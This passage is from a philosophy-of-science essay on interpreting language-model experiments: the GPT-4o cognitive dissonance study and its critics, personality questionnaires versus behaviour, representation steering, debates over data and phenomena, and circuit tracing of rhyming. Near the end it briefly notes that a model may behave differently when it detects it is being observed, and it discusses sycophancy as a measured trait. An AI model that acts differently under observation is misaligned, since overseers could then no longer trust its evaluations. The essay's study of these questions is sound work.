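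Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference, and Lehr told PsyPost that the result astonished him. They are therefore less likely to have adjusted the experiment until it produced the answer they wanted. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of the human sense of self, because preferring consistency with one's own free choices seems to require a self. They think the model most likely mimics a human pattern, and they don't claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

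### How much can the surrounding text explain?

Lehr and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, which they call a context window effect. The context window is the text that a model can draw on when it computes the next word, and in these conversations it included the essay. After 600 words of praise for Putin, further praise may be more likely to follow.

This explains why ratings followed the essays, even when the model had no choice. Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations without choice and 2.32 with it. So about three quarters of the difference was present without choice, when dissonance theory predicts little or no change in people. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual by human standards and may reflect a second process, such as carry-over from the text.

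The results may differ from dissonance in another way, because an essay creates dissonance only if it conflicts with what the writer already thinks. If GPT-4o's view of Putin was already rather negative, an essay against him would have created no conflict, yet its ratings still fell after such essays. Self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, or carry-over could explain that case. The title of the January 2025 preprint used "cognitive consistency", which covers both dissonance and self-perception, but the published title used the narrower term "cognitive dissonance".

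The remaining quarter of the gap is harder to explain. If only the essay's tone carried over, the effect should have been the same with and without choice, as long as the essays were equally good. To check whether they were, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings barely reduced the effect of choice. Better essays are therefore a less likely explanation, though the adjustment can remove only the differences that Claude's ratings picked up.

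A stricter test is possible with a model but not with a person. A researcher could insert the essays written under free choice into conversations that begin with the order to write, as if the model had written them there, and insert the essays written under orders into the free-choice conversations. If the ratings depended on the essay and not on the instruction, essay quality would explain the effect.

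The choice and no-choice prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. Both begin by mentioning both kinds of essay. The choice prompt then gives a practical reason for wanting one of them, and asks for a case that Putin is "either a good or a bad leader". The no-choice prompt gives no such reason, asks for one side only, and adds a blunt demand. The control prompts contain a similar demand to write about the normal distribution, so the control conditions correct for any general effect of the demand on ratings of Putin, but not for an effect that arises only when someone insists on praise or criticism of him.

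Lehr and colleagues also used only one wording for each condition, so we can't tell from even 900 conversations how much the effect of choice depends on the phrasing. Testing several wordings would help, as would varying the permission, the stated reason and the insistence separately.

The results don't fit well with sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A user who insists on a positive essay might seem to admire Putin, while one who needs positive essays because she already has plenty of negative ones gives less sign of her own opinion. Sycophancy should therefore have produced a larger shift when the model was ordered to write the positive essay, but the shift was larger when the model was given a choice.

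### The critics and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the context window is "a fact, not a rival hypothesis". Everything a model writes depends on the text in its context, and the words "freely choose" are part of that text. Small changes in a prompt often have large and odd effects, and Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that the effect of these words is different in kind.

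Critics are right that a context effect can depend on choice. People who write what they believe probably express the same view afterwards more often than people who write under orders. A model that had learned this pattern from its training text would give more extreme ratings after a free choice, even without a sense of self. But the general claim that the ratings depend on the context window can't be used to choose between explanations, because it is compatible with every possible result, including one where choice reduced the shift. Critics need a more specific claim, such as the one about sincere writing, before they can test it against dissonance.

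Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study in three versions: through the chat website, through OpenAI's programming interface, and with the whole conversation in a single message. In every version, the ratings followed the essay, whether the model had written it or the user had supplied it.

This shows that the model's ratings can shift without it writing an essay, which weakens the case for dissonance in the first study. It doesn't show that authorship makes no difference, because the shift could occur in both conditions and still be larger in one. People, too, can be persuaded by other people's essays and still experience dissonance about their own. None of the three experiments varied choice, which was the basis of the argument for an analogue of the self.

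In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. A finding that it matters who wrote the essay would help their case, but the differences between the choice and no-choice prompts would still need separate tests.

No one seems to have independently repeated the choice experiment. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) also use the term "cognitive dissonance", but they describe several models contradicting themselves. A model could contradict itself often without its ratings following its essays, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the essay study.

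A researcher could separate the main explanations by showing the model an essay that someone else wrote. In some conversations, she would say that a pro-Putin essay was written by a student who was free to pick a side. In others, she would say that the student who wrote the same essay was told which side to take. If the model has learned that people write sincerely when they choose their side, and that sincere views tend to continue, the first version should shift its ratings more. If the effect depends on the model treating the choice as its own, whether the student had a choice shouldn't matter.

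| Result | The essay's tone carries over | Free writing counts as sincere | Analogue of dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings follow the essay | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| They shift a lot even under orders | Predicted | Needs carry-over as well | Needs carry-over as well |
| They shift more after the model's own free choice | Not predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| They shift more after a stranger's free choice (untested) | Not predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |

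Feest's account fits this dispute well. Both sides can accept that these prompts produce these ratings. They can use the effect of choice as evidence about something less well understood, which is how a model's earlier text, and the circumstances in which it was written, affect the opinions it later expresses. It is too early to ask for a theory of machine dissonance when it is still unclear whether dissonance is the right description.

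### When a questionnaire and a task disagree

In the essay study, one effect had several possible interpretations. Two procedures meant to detect the same trait can also give different results. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' self-reports on personality questionnaires with their behavior in tasks.

Each model completed the Big Five Inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a questionnaire on self-regulation. It answered each item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The first comparison was between six base models and versions of them trained to follow instructions. After this training, answers varied less for five of the six traits. The traits also correlated much as they do in people. For example, higher conscientiousness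 came with higher self-regulation.

From that alone, someone could easily conclude that these models have stable personalities. Han and colleagues then gave 12 instruction-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing gains from good cards against losses from bad ones. Other tasks tested whether it linked social groups with good or bad words, how well its confidence matched its accuracy on factual questions, and whether that confidence stayed the same on review. The last task tested whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed.

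Studies of people suggest which traits should go with which behaviours, for example that extraverts take more risks. In the models, about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Six traits, five task measures and 12 models make 360 associations. If all of them were tested, the 24 per cent that were significant come to about 86, while chance alone should produce about 18 at the usual 5 per cent threshold. This suggests that the questionnaires did have some relation to behaviour, though not the one found in humans, unless the tests were too lenient. They may have been, because repeated runs of one model are not independent.

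The larger models' associations went in the human direction somewhat more often, 64 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. Only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance, and with 12 models there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one would pass a 5 per cent test by luck. If the trend with size is real, though, more capable models might agree more closely with humans.

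The comparison to people is also a problem. Psychologists compare different people to find that extraverts take more risks. Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model and task, so they tested whether a language model takes more risks under the conditions in which it reports being more extraverted. If a checkpoint has a fixed level of extraversion, most of the variation in its questionnaire answers is noise, which can't predict behaviour. Their test is like checking whether one person gambles more on days when she happens to score a point higher on the same questionnaire. Weak associations within a language model are therefore compatible with real traits that differ between models.

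Another of their experiments avoids this problem by changing the questionnaire scores on purpose. When models were prompted to adopt an agreeable persona, their agreeableness scores rose strongly (a coefficient of 3.95). Their tendency to give in to the user on moral dilemmas, which should rise with agreeableness, hardly changed (0.03, p = 0.67). The questionnaire result is almost guaranteed, since a model told to be agreeable only has to repeat that instruction when asked whether it is agreeable. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can produce a high score without the behaviour that people expect to go with it.

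Han and colleagues describe this as a dissociation between models' self-reports and their behavior. Such a disagreement has at least three possible interpretations, with different consequences.

The model may have no trait of the kind either procedure was meant to detect. If so, its answers on different agreeableness questionnaires and its tendency to give in on different tasks should also vary without any pattern.

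The model may instead have two tendencies, a stable way of describing itself and a stable way of behaving. Results would then be consistent across questionnaires and across tasks, but the questionnaire results would not predict behaviour on the tasks. That would be a discovery about models, since people's self-descriptions do predict their behaviour to some extent. One possible explanation is instruction training, which made the self-descriptions more stable and may have had less effect on what the models do.

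One of the procedures may also be invalid. The tasks could be at fault as well as the questionnaire, even though behaviour is what matters to users. The confidence task is supposed to measure honesty, but a model can be badly overconfident without being dishonest. The moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so a model that changes its mind may be open to argument rather than eager to conform. When the rebuilt detector at NAL stopped showing neutral currents, a fault in the newer procedure caused the disagreement with CERN.

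A researcher could calibrate the questionnaire and the tasks by training copies of a model to give in to users at several known rates, then checking which procedure tracks the difference. If the tasks track it and the questionnaire doesn't, she has a reason to distrust the questionnaire as a measure of giving in. She would still need several questionnaires and several tasks for the same trait to find out whether the model has two tendencies or none. Han and colleagues had one questionnaire for each trait and few tasks for any one kind of behaviour, so their results are better evidence that the questionnaires and tasks disagree than of why they disagree.

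### Does a model use what it represents?

Researchers with access to a model's internal computation can also ask whether the variable in a psychological explanation influences the model's behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked this about the realization effect, in which people's risk-taking after a loss depends on whether they have settled it. A gambler who is down 100 francs tends to take more risk before he settles up, perhaps to win the money back, and less once he has paid.

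Walsh and Barkett first gave 25 models stories about gains and losses and asked each for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. They collected more than 50,000 responses. The answers varied systematically with the story, but larger settled losses led to higher bets, whereas in people they lead to lower ones. A researcher who checked only whether the models responded differently to open and settled accounts could have reported a successful replication.

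They then looked inside Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. They took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and averaged the differences in the numbers one layer computed to get a direction in the model's internal state. In 91 per cent of 756 new pairs, the settled version lay further along that direction than the open one, so the model's internal state carries information about whether the outcome is settled.

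To find out whether the model uses this information when it bets, they pushed its internal state along the direction while it answered. If the direction controlled risk-taking, pushing one way should raise the bets and the other way should lower them. At equal strength, the average bet rose slightly both ways, by 7 francs one way and 12 the other, and the median change was zero. Within pairs of prompts, differences along the direction were also almost uncorrelated with differences in the bets (0.07) or in risk preference (0.001).

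Walsh and Barkett conclude that a model can represent a variable without relying on it. Their data are compatible with that, but the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place. They changed the internal state in only one layer of one model, and only at the last position of the text. They also checked the intervention by asking the model whether an outcome was open or settled, which is the distinction the direction is meant to capture. Pushing towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14 to 20 per cent, and accuracy stayed close to chance. The check is rough evidence, because it used a slightly different version of the direction and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. But if the intervention can barely change the model's answer to a direct question about the distinction, its failure to change the bets is weak evidence that the model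 does not use the distinction when it bets.

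## Does the distinction stand up to its critics?

When researchers argue about what an effect shows, they take for granted that some patterns in their data reflect a stable feature of the model and others don't. The philosopher James McAllister denies that anything in the data marks the difference. McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, starts from a mathematical fact. Anyone can write a data set as the sum of any pattern at all and a remainder:

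data = pattern + noise

"Noise" here means only what remains after subtracting the pattern, whether or not anyone made an error. Many patterns fit the five invented readings for lead (327.1, 327.9, 327.3, 327.8 and 327.4).

| Pattern | Average leftover per reading | Sixth reading it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A constant 327.5 | 0.28 | 327.5 |
| Low and high readings alternate, around 327.27 and 327.85 | 0.09 | 327.85 |
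| A smooth curve (a fourth-degree polynomial) through all five points | 0 | 319.6 |

Bogen and Woodward choose the constant, although the other two patterns leave less noise. Woodward had described the patterns that matter as stable, fairly simple and recurrent, but McAllister answers that infinitely many patterns have each of these properties. To narrow them down, someone must also set a limit on the noise, and the data don't determine that limit. Bogen and Woodward also can't pick out the patterns that good theories explain, because their account would be circular if it used phenomena to say what theories explain and then used what theories explain to identify phenomena. McAllister concludes that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, while Newton described them as curves that depart slightly from ellipses because the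 planets attract one another. On McAllister's view, they chose different patterns, with different amounts of noise, in records of the same motions.

McAllister (2026) goes further in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, arguing that every pattern in a data set is evidence of some cause, because something in the world caused every part of the data. For example, astronomers who recorded the light of stars used to ignore the dark lines that ozone in the earth's atmosphere adds to a spectrum, treating them as noise. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin reanalysed such records, using the lines as evidence of how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

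The obvious reply is to take a sixth reading. The smooth curve predicts 319.6 degrees, so if the reading is 327.4, the curve misses it by 7.8 degrees. McAllister expects this reply and says that the curve is still present in the six readings, only with more noise than before. No reading could then refute any pattern, but being "present in the data" would mean very little. Someone who used the curve to predict the sixth reading would still have been wrong.

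In his 2011 restatement, Woodward replies by separating the choice of a question from the assumptions about error needed to answer it, which McAllister conflates. Investigators' interests determine which question they ask, but not whether those assumptions are true, for example the assumption that the thermometer doesn't read two degrees high.

### One log, several patterns

Both views can be tried on a single set of outputs. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 science questions and 100 history questions and meets each correct answer with two kinds of objection, a plain one and one that cites an expert. With five runs of each combination, she has 2,000 replies. The invented switching rates are:

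| Questions | Plain objection | Objection citing an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 30% | 50% |
| History | 50% | 70% |

Someone who studies topics will report that the model gives way 20 percentage points more often on history, while someone who studies wording will report that it does so 20 points more often when the user cites an expert. A manager who wants a single figure will report an overall rate of 50 per cent. All three are right, though each averages over a difference that another is looking for. McAllister is correct that nothing about the model determines which of these questions is worth asking.

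She could also sort the replies by 500 arbitrary rules about the clock, such as whether the run began in an even-numbered second. If each rule divides the replies in half and has nothing to do with the model, the largest gap among the 500 will still typically be about 7 points. On McAllister's account, this gap is as much a phenomenon as the gap between topics. But if she collects 2,000 new replies, the clock gap will probably shrink to almost nothing, whereas a real effect of topic will again be around 20 points. She can therefore tell the two apart without stipulating a noise limit.

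Stipulation helps even less with confounders. Suppose she collected all the science replies in March and all the history replies in September, and the developer updated the model in between. The 20-point gap might then come from the update. Her decision to study topic doesn't establish that topic caused the gap. To find out, she has to run both kinds of question on the same checkpoint.

McAllister's argument gives researchers a good reason to publish whole logs and not just averages, since others may want the data they discarded. But it doesn't show that an effect and an artifact differ only in what investigators choose to call them.

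### What a sample leaves out

Bruce Glymour (2000), in *Data and Phenomena: A Distinction Reconsidered*, finds the distinction unnecessary and rejects both McAllister's version and the original. As *The interplay of data models and theories in machine learning* summarises his argument, statisticians already distinguish the structure of a sample from the structure of the population it comes from. If data and phenomena are these two structures, Bogen and Woodward have only renamed them. If they are something else, statisticians don't need them to infer the population's structure from a sample.

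A good deal of work on prompts supports him. Calculating the standard error for 20 wordings requires only a sample and a population. The company that sorts emails with one fixed prompt would gain nothing by calling its error rate a phenomenon.

But a researcher can know everything about a population and still be wrong about what she has found. The model that picks the first of two options 80 per cent of the time will agree 80 per cent of the time on a survey that always lists "agree" first. If she put every question in the survey to the model, there would be no sampling error, and 80 per cent would be the true figure for that population of prompts. She would still be wrong to take it for an opinion, because it is an artifact of the order of the options. Glymour could answer that she chose the wrong population and should have included both orders. That's true, but she can see this only by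 asking what else could have produced the 80 per cent, and knowing the difference between a sample and a population wouldn't lead her to ask that.

Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance of the notion of a scientific phenomenon*, makes a similar point with the first planet that astronomers found around another sunlike star. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz measured the speed at which the star 51 Pegasi moves towards or away from the earth. The speed rose and fell regularly, and a sine curve fitted the measurements well. A planet pulling on the star would produce that curve, but so could a pulsating star or a rotating star with spots. More measurements of the same kind would have given a better curve but would not have shown which of these produced it. Apel counts the planet as the phenomenon, because theories of planet formation explain it and are supported by it.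 If he is right, phenomena are not patterns in the data, and Glymour's objection and much of McAllister's no longer apply, since both treat phenomena as patterns.

Apel's reply is convincing for planets and for the essays about Putin, where one stable difference in ratings had several possible causes. It is less convincing when the claim is only that a model does something at a certain rate. In that case the phenomenon may well be a population average, as Glymour says, and the difficulty is choosing the population.

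The researcher has to choose which population of prompts to average over, because statistics doesn't settle that, and her choice can change the answer a lot. The choice matters less with lead, because one pure sample is much like another. Suppose that the four rates in the table hold wherever people use the model. On a science site where 90 per cent of objections are plain and the rest cite an expert, the model gives way 32 per cent of the time (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50). On a history forum where 80 per cent of objections cite an expert, it gives way 66 per cent of the time (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70). Both are correct population averages for the same checkpoint, but neither is much use to people working with other populations. The four rates are more useful, because she can weight them by the mix of prompts on a third site to predict the average there before sampling any replies.

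Once a researcher has specified a population, the distinction adds at most a prompt to ask what would stay the same in a different population. Many statisticians ask this too, but Glymour's pair of terms doesn't require them to.

### Theory at the detector

Glymour also denied that evidence for theories has to be "theory-laden", meaning that it already depends on some theory. Samuel Schindler thinks it often is. Bogen and Woodward hold that scientists can establish that their data are reliable without using the theory under test. Schindler (2009), in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction, forms of theory-ladenness*, disputes this with two cases. In the first, scientists ignored data on the striped magnetism of the ocean floor because the data seemed irrelevant from their theoretical point of view. In the second, the neutral current, Schindler argues that the theory under test was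 critical to judging whether the data were reliable.

The history of neutral currents gives him some support. Without the theory, physicists might have kept attributing showers without muons to neutrons, and the American detector might never have stored such events.

Woodward answers that a theory can motivate a measurement and supply the words for describing its result without explaining the data. Weinberg's theory gave physicists a reason to look at showers without muons and a name for what they might be, but it didn't predict how many neutrons came out of the shielding. They calculated that number from what they knew about nuclear collisions, and later checked the calculation with protons of known energy, a test that would have come out the same if neutral currents did not exist. Woodward's answer therefore works for the neutron background, but it describes less well how individual physicists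 reached their conclusions, since people who expect an effect may stop looking for faults once they find it.

Atmospheric science presents a harder case. *The interplay of data models and theories* describes Greg Lusk's account of how scientists measure the gases in the air from the light they absorb. Different mixtures of gases at different heights can produce very similar spectra, so scientists can't identify the mixture from the spectrum alone. Instead, they use a theory of how radiation passes through air to calculate the spectrum that each candidate mixture would produce, and compare the results with the instrument's record. They therefore derive data from theory as a normal part of the inference. This is an exception to the claims of 1988, but Woodward's later account can accommodate it. The derivation uses a theory of radiation, and the gas measurements may then be used to test a different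 theory about the climate. Problems arise when the theory being tested is also the one used to derive the data.

In prompt experiments, that can easily happen in the scoring. McCoy and colleagues used a theory about next-word prediction to decide which ciphers to try. This is harmless, because anyone can check whether a decoded sentence is right without believing the theory. But a researcher who expects models to give way under pressure might discard replies that seem to her to miss the point. Suppose she drops 200 of 1,000 replies and finds that the model switched in 480 of the other 800, or 60 per cent. The rate over all 1,000 would be 48 per cent if none of the discarded replies was a switch, and 68 per cent if all of them were. She can guard against bias by having people who don't know her hypothesis decide which replies to exclude, and by publishing the exclusions, and Schindler's two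 cases are a good argument for doing so.

### Models fitted straight to data

Norelli, Votsis and Williamson accept that data and phenomena differ, but they reject the rule that scientists must pass through phenomena to get from data to theory. They argue that machine learning goes directly from data to theory and from theory to data.

They describe neural networks trained on lung scans that doctors had labelled as showing malignant or benign nodules. Given one nodule of each kind, the best networks rank the malignant one higher nearly 90 per cent of the time. The network that won a competition in 2017 still distinguished the two kinds well when the nodules were matched for size, so something besides size must matter for diagnosis. In another study, a program trained on people's smoking histories and reported symptoms identified chest pain as an important sign of lung cancer, although more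 traditional models had given it too little weight.

Their best case uses causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Xue and colleagues built such networks from genetic data on tumours to find which mutations change the activity of which genes. They divided breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms, and glioblastomas, a kind of brain tumour, into six. Patients in different groups tend to fare differently, and doctors can test the networks' predictions on new patients. Researchers can therefore build the networks from data and use them to predict data and make claims about causes, without having to name a phenomenon.

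Norelli, Votsis and Williamson concede that these models are narrower than most theories, that their outputs are more like simulated observations than real ones, and that the lung network is a black box with minimal explanatory power. They could also have conceded that a causal network predicts how outcomes are distributed among patients, rather than what will appear in one patient's file. A distribution that recurs in new patients at other hospitals is very close to what Bogen and Woodward mean by a phenomenon. Xue and colleagues don't use the word "phenomenon", but they may still have inferred one from their data.

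Still, the objection shows that scientists can make predictions without first describing a phenomenon. A researcher could train a classifier on half of her log to predict from the prompt alone whether a model will switch, and it might get 85 per cent of the other half right. Suppose she then changes the system prompt, and it gets only 58 per cent right. The classifier had mostly learned the peculiarities of her setup. It was still an accurate model of the data, and a company that never changes its system prompt could use it. But to draw conclusions about the language model, she would have to find out which of the classifier's rules still held after the change, which means separating the local factors from the rest.

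### A reply that anyone can compute

One objection to the distinction is that data from language models, unlike thermometer readings, may be open to systematic explanation. Bogen and Woodward thought that data rarely get such explanations, partly because so many unknown causes shape each record. But with an open model, a researcher has the weights, the prompt and the random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. A computer can work out the whole reply from these, apart from small irregularities in the hardware. In Woodward's formula, d_i = f(M, u_i), the function f is then a program and every u_i is recorded.

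Suppose that the first word of a reply decides whether the model switches its answer, and that the word that begins a switch has a probability of 0.6. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks that word if the number is below 0.6. In one run it draws 0.43 and the model switches. In the next it draws 0.71 and the model keeps its answer. Since the prompt and the weights were the same both times, the two random numbers fully explain why the replies differed, but they are of no use in a theory of language models. This fits Woodward's (1989) claim that data typically hold no theoretical interest except as evidence for phenomena.

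We still need to explain why the probability was 0.6. The computer derives this too, using roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications per token for a model with 8 billion weights. Someone could print them all out and check every step. She would then have a complete derivation, but she still couldn't say which part of the prompt mattered, or whether a politer objection would have lowered the probability to 0.3. She could run the politer version to find out, but that would only give her another derivation of the same kind.

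For this reason, Woodward distinguishes deriving an outcome from explaining it systematically. Deriving an outcome means showing that it follows from certain laws and starting conditions, and he can allow that this is possible in principle for any thermometer reading. A systematic explanation must also cover cases that came out differently. In a passage that Norelli, Votsis and Williamson quote, he and Bogen expected "little scientific point" in deriving data "even if this were possible".

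For language models, deriving a single record is possible in practice, so one of their reasons no longer applies. Their other reason, that scientists learn very little about anything else from an account of a single record, still applies. But the derivation is useful to scientists because it makes better experiments possible. A researcher can change one word of the prompt, keep the weights and random numbers the same, and be almost certain that any difference in the reply comes from that word.

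### Tracing a couplet

Some interpretability researchers try to explain a single output with an account much shorter than the full calculation. Friedman and Duede describe one such method, called circuit tracing. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which simpler components stand in for parts of the original. They train these components to produce the same outputs from the same inputs with far fewer active units. They then look for features, which are parts of the model that people can often interpret, such as one connected with a particular word. Finally, they map how the features affect one another and the probability of the next token.

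In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used this method to study how Anthropic's model Claude writes a rhyming couplet. Friedman and Duede discuss an assessment of this work by the philosopher Williams, who asks whether models have anything like intentions. He finds evidence that features can concern a word at least ten tokens ahead. He also notes that when the model has selected "hat" as the last word of a couplet, the alternative "cat" often still influences how it writes the line.

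This is a much better candidate for a systematic explanation than 16 billion sums. It bears on whether a model plans, which even a perfect success rate at the "lighthouse" story could not establish. Researchers can also test it by weakening the feature for "hat", which should change the line. If the trace is right, one output has something close to a systematic explanation, which makes it another exception to Bogen and Woodward's generalisation.

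Very little of the detail would carry over to a different prompt, because a couplet that ends in "stone" involves other words and so other features. The broader claim that the model prepares candidates for the last word before it writes the line might carry over, but one traced couplet is only one observation of this. Suppose researchers take 200 new couplets, suppress the feature for the expected rhyme before the second line begins, and find that the ending changes in 120 of them (60%). When they suppress an unrelated feature equally strongly, it changes in 20 (10%). Advance preparation would then account for about 50 of the 60 percentage points. It would be common but not universal, and the researchers still wouldn't know whether the model does anything similar when it writes an email.

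In this experiment, the traces and interventions are data and the habit of preparing a rhyme is the phenomenon, so the distinction also applies inside the model. The usual worry about artifacts applies too, because researchers do the tracing on a replacement model. The replacement may produce the same word through different computations, so they have to confirm the result by intervening in the original model.

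Williams also discusses function vectors, which researchers construct from many prompts. They show a model a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and find the attention heads (components that move information from one part of the text to another) that contribute most to its success. They then average each of these heads' output over many examples of the task and add the averages together, which gives a set of numbers that can cause the model to carry out the task. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each prompt, much as taking the mean of the lead readings removes the errors of single readings. A function vector is therefore more likely than a trace to explain the model's next reply, though it explains less about any single reply.

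### Feathers, fish and internal access

Friedman and Duede doubt that methods of either kind can show what an internal state is for unless researchers also study behaviour in many settings. They borrow the argument from Krakauer and colleagues, who made it about neuroscience in 2017. Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody who examined an ostrich feather on its own would conclude that flight exists.

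Their more detailed example concerns fish that sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. When two of them meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists had studied this response with electrical signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produces a narrow, local signal, and that signals across the whole body mostly have to do with communication. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Their earlier recordings were accurate, but they had tested the fish in only one of the situations that mattered.

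Friedman and Duede see the same risk in the study of language models. Researchers trained a model on the moves of the board game Othello and then used probes to look for a representation of the board. The results depended heavily on whether the researchers labelled the pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", so a probe can fail because people looked for the wrong concept. Friedman and Duede also dispute Williams's reading of the couplet. Williams takes the influence of "cat" as a sign that the model hasn't committed to "hat" the way a person with an intention would. They reply that people often keep a second plan available while they carry out the first. The trace is compatible with both readings. A researcher might distinguish between them by forbidding "hat" when the line is half written and checking whether the model moves to "cat" more smoothly than to other rhymes.

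Friedman and Duede oppose Goldstein and Levinstein's view, which they quote, that behavioural evidence about language models is limited but that "we have perfect internal access". This access is a weak reply on its own, because having all the numbers is not the same as knowing what they do. A stronger reply is that behaviour also leaves rival explanations open. In the essays about Putin, 900 conversations did not settle whether the model was preserving its own consistency or continuing a text that seemed sincere. Changing a prompt usually changes several things at once, but researchers can intervene inside the model without changing the prompt. And if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, more tests may not reveal this, while an internal measurement might. Friedman and Duede themselves acknowledge that a model's behaviour may change when it detects that it is being observed.

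One of Friedman and Duede's own examples shows how behavioural evidence alone can be useful, and where it falls short. Sui, Duede and colleagues found that when models make things up, the text reads more like a story, and Friedman and Duede recommend using this to pick out replies to check more carefully. Suppose that 10 per cent of replies contain inventions, and that a story-like style flags 60 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. Only 18 per cent of the flagged replies (6 out of 33) would contain an invention, but that is nearly double the overall rate, so the flag would still be useful. However, it would miss inventions written in the style of an encyclopedia, and without some idea of why invention and storytelling go together, nobody could predict when to expect those.

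Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a role, but claim it is neither the only one nor the largest. Their examples support the view that researchers need behaviour to find out what an internal measurement measures, but not their claim that internal methods have a lesser role. They also ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Suppressing a rhyme in 200 new couplets, with an unrelated feature as the control, could be as severe a test of planning as any that used prompts alone.
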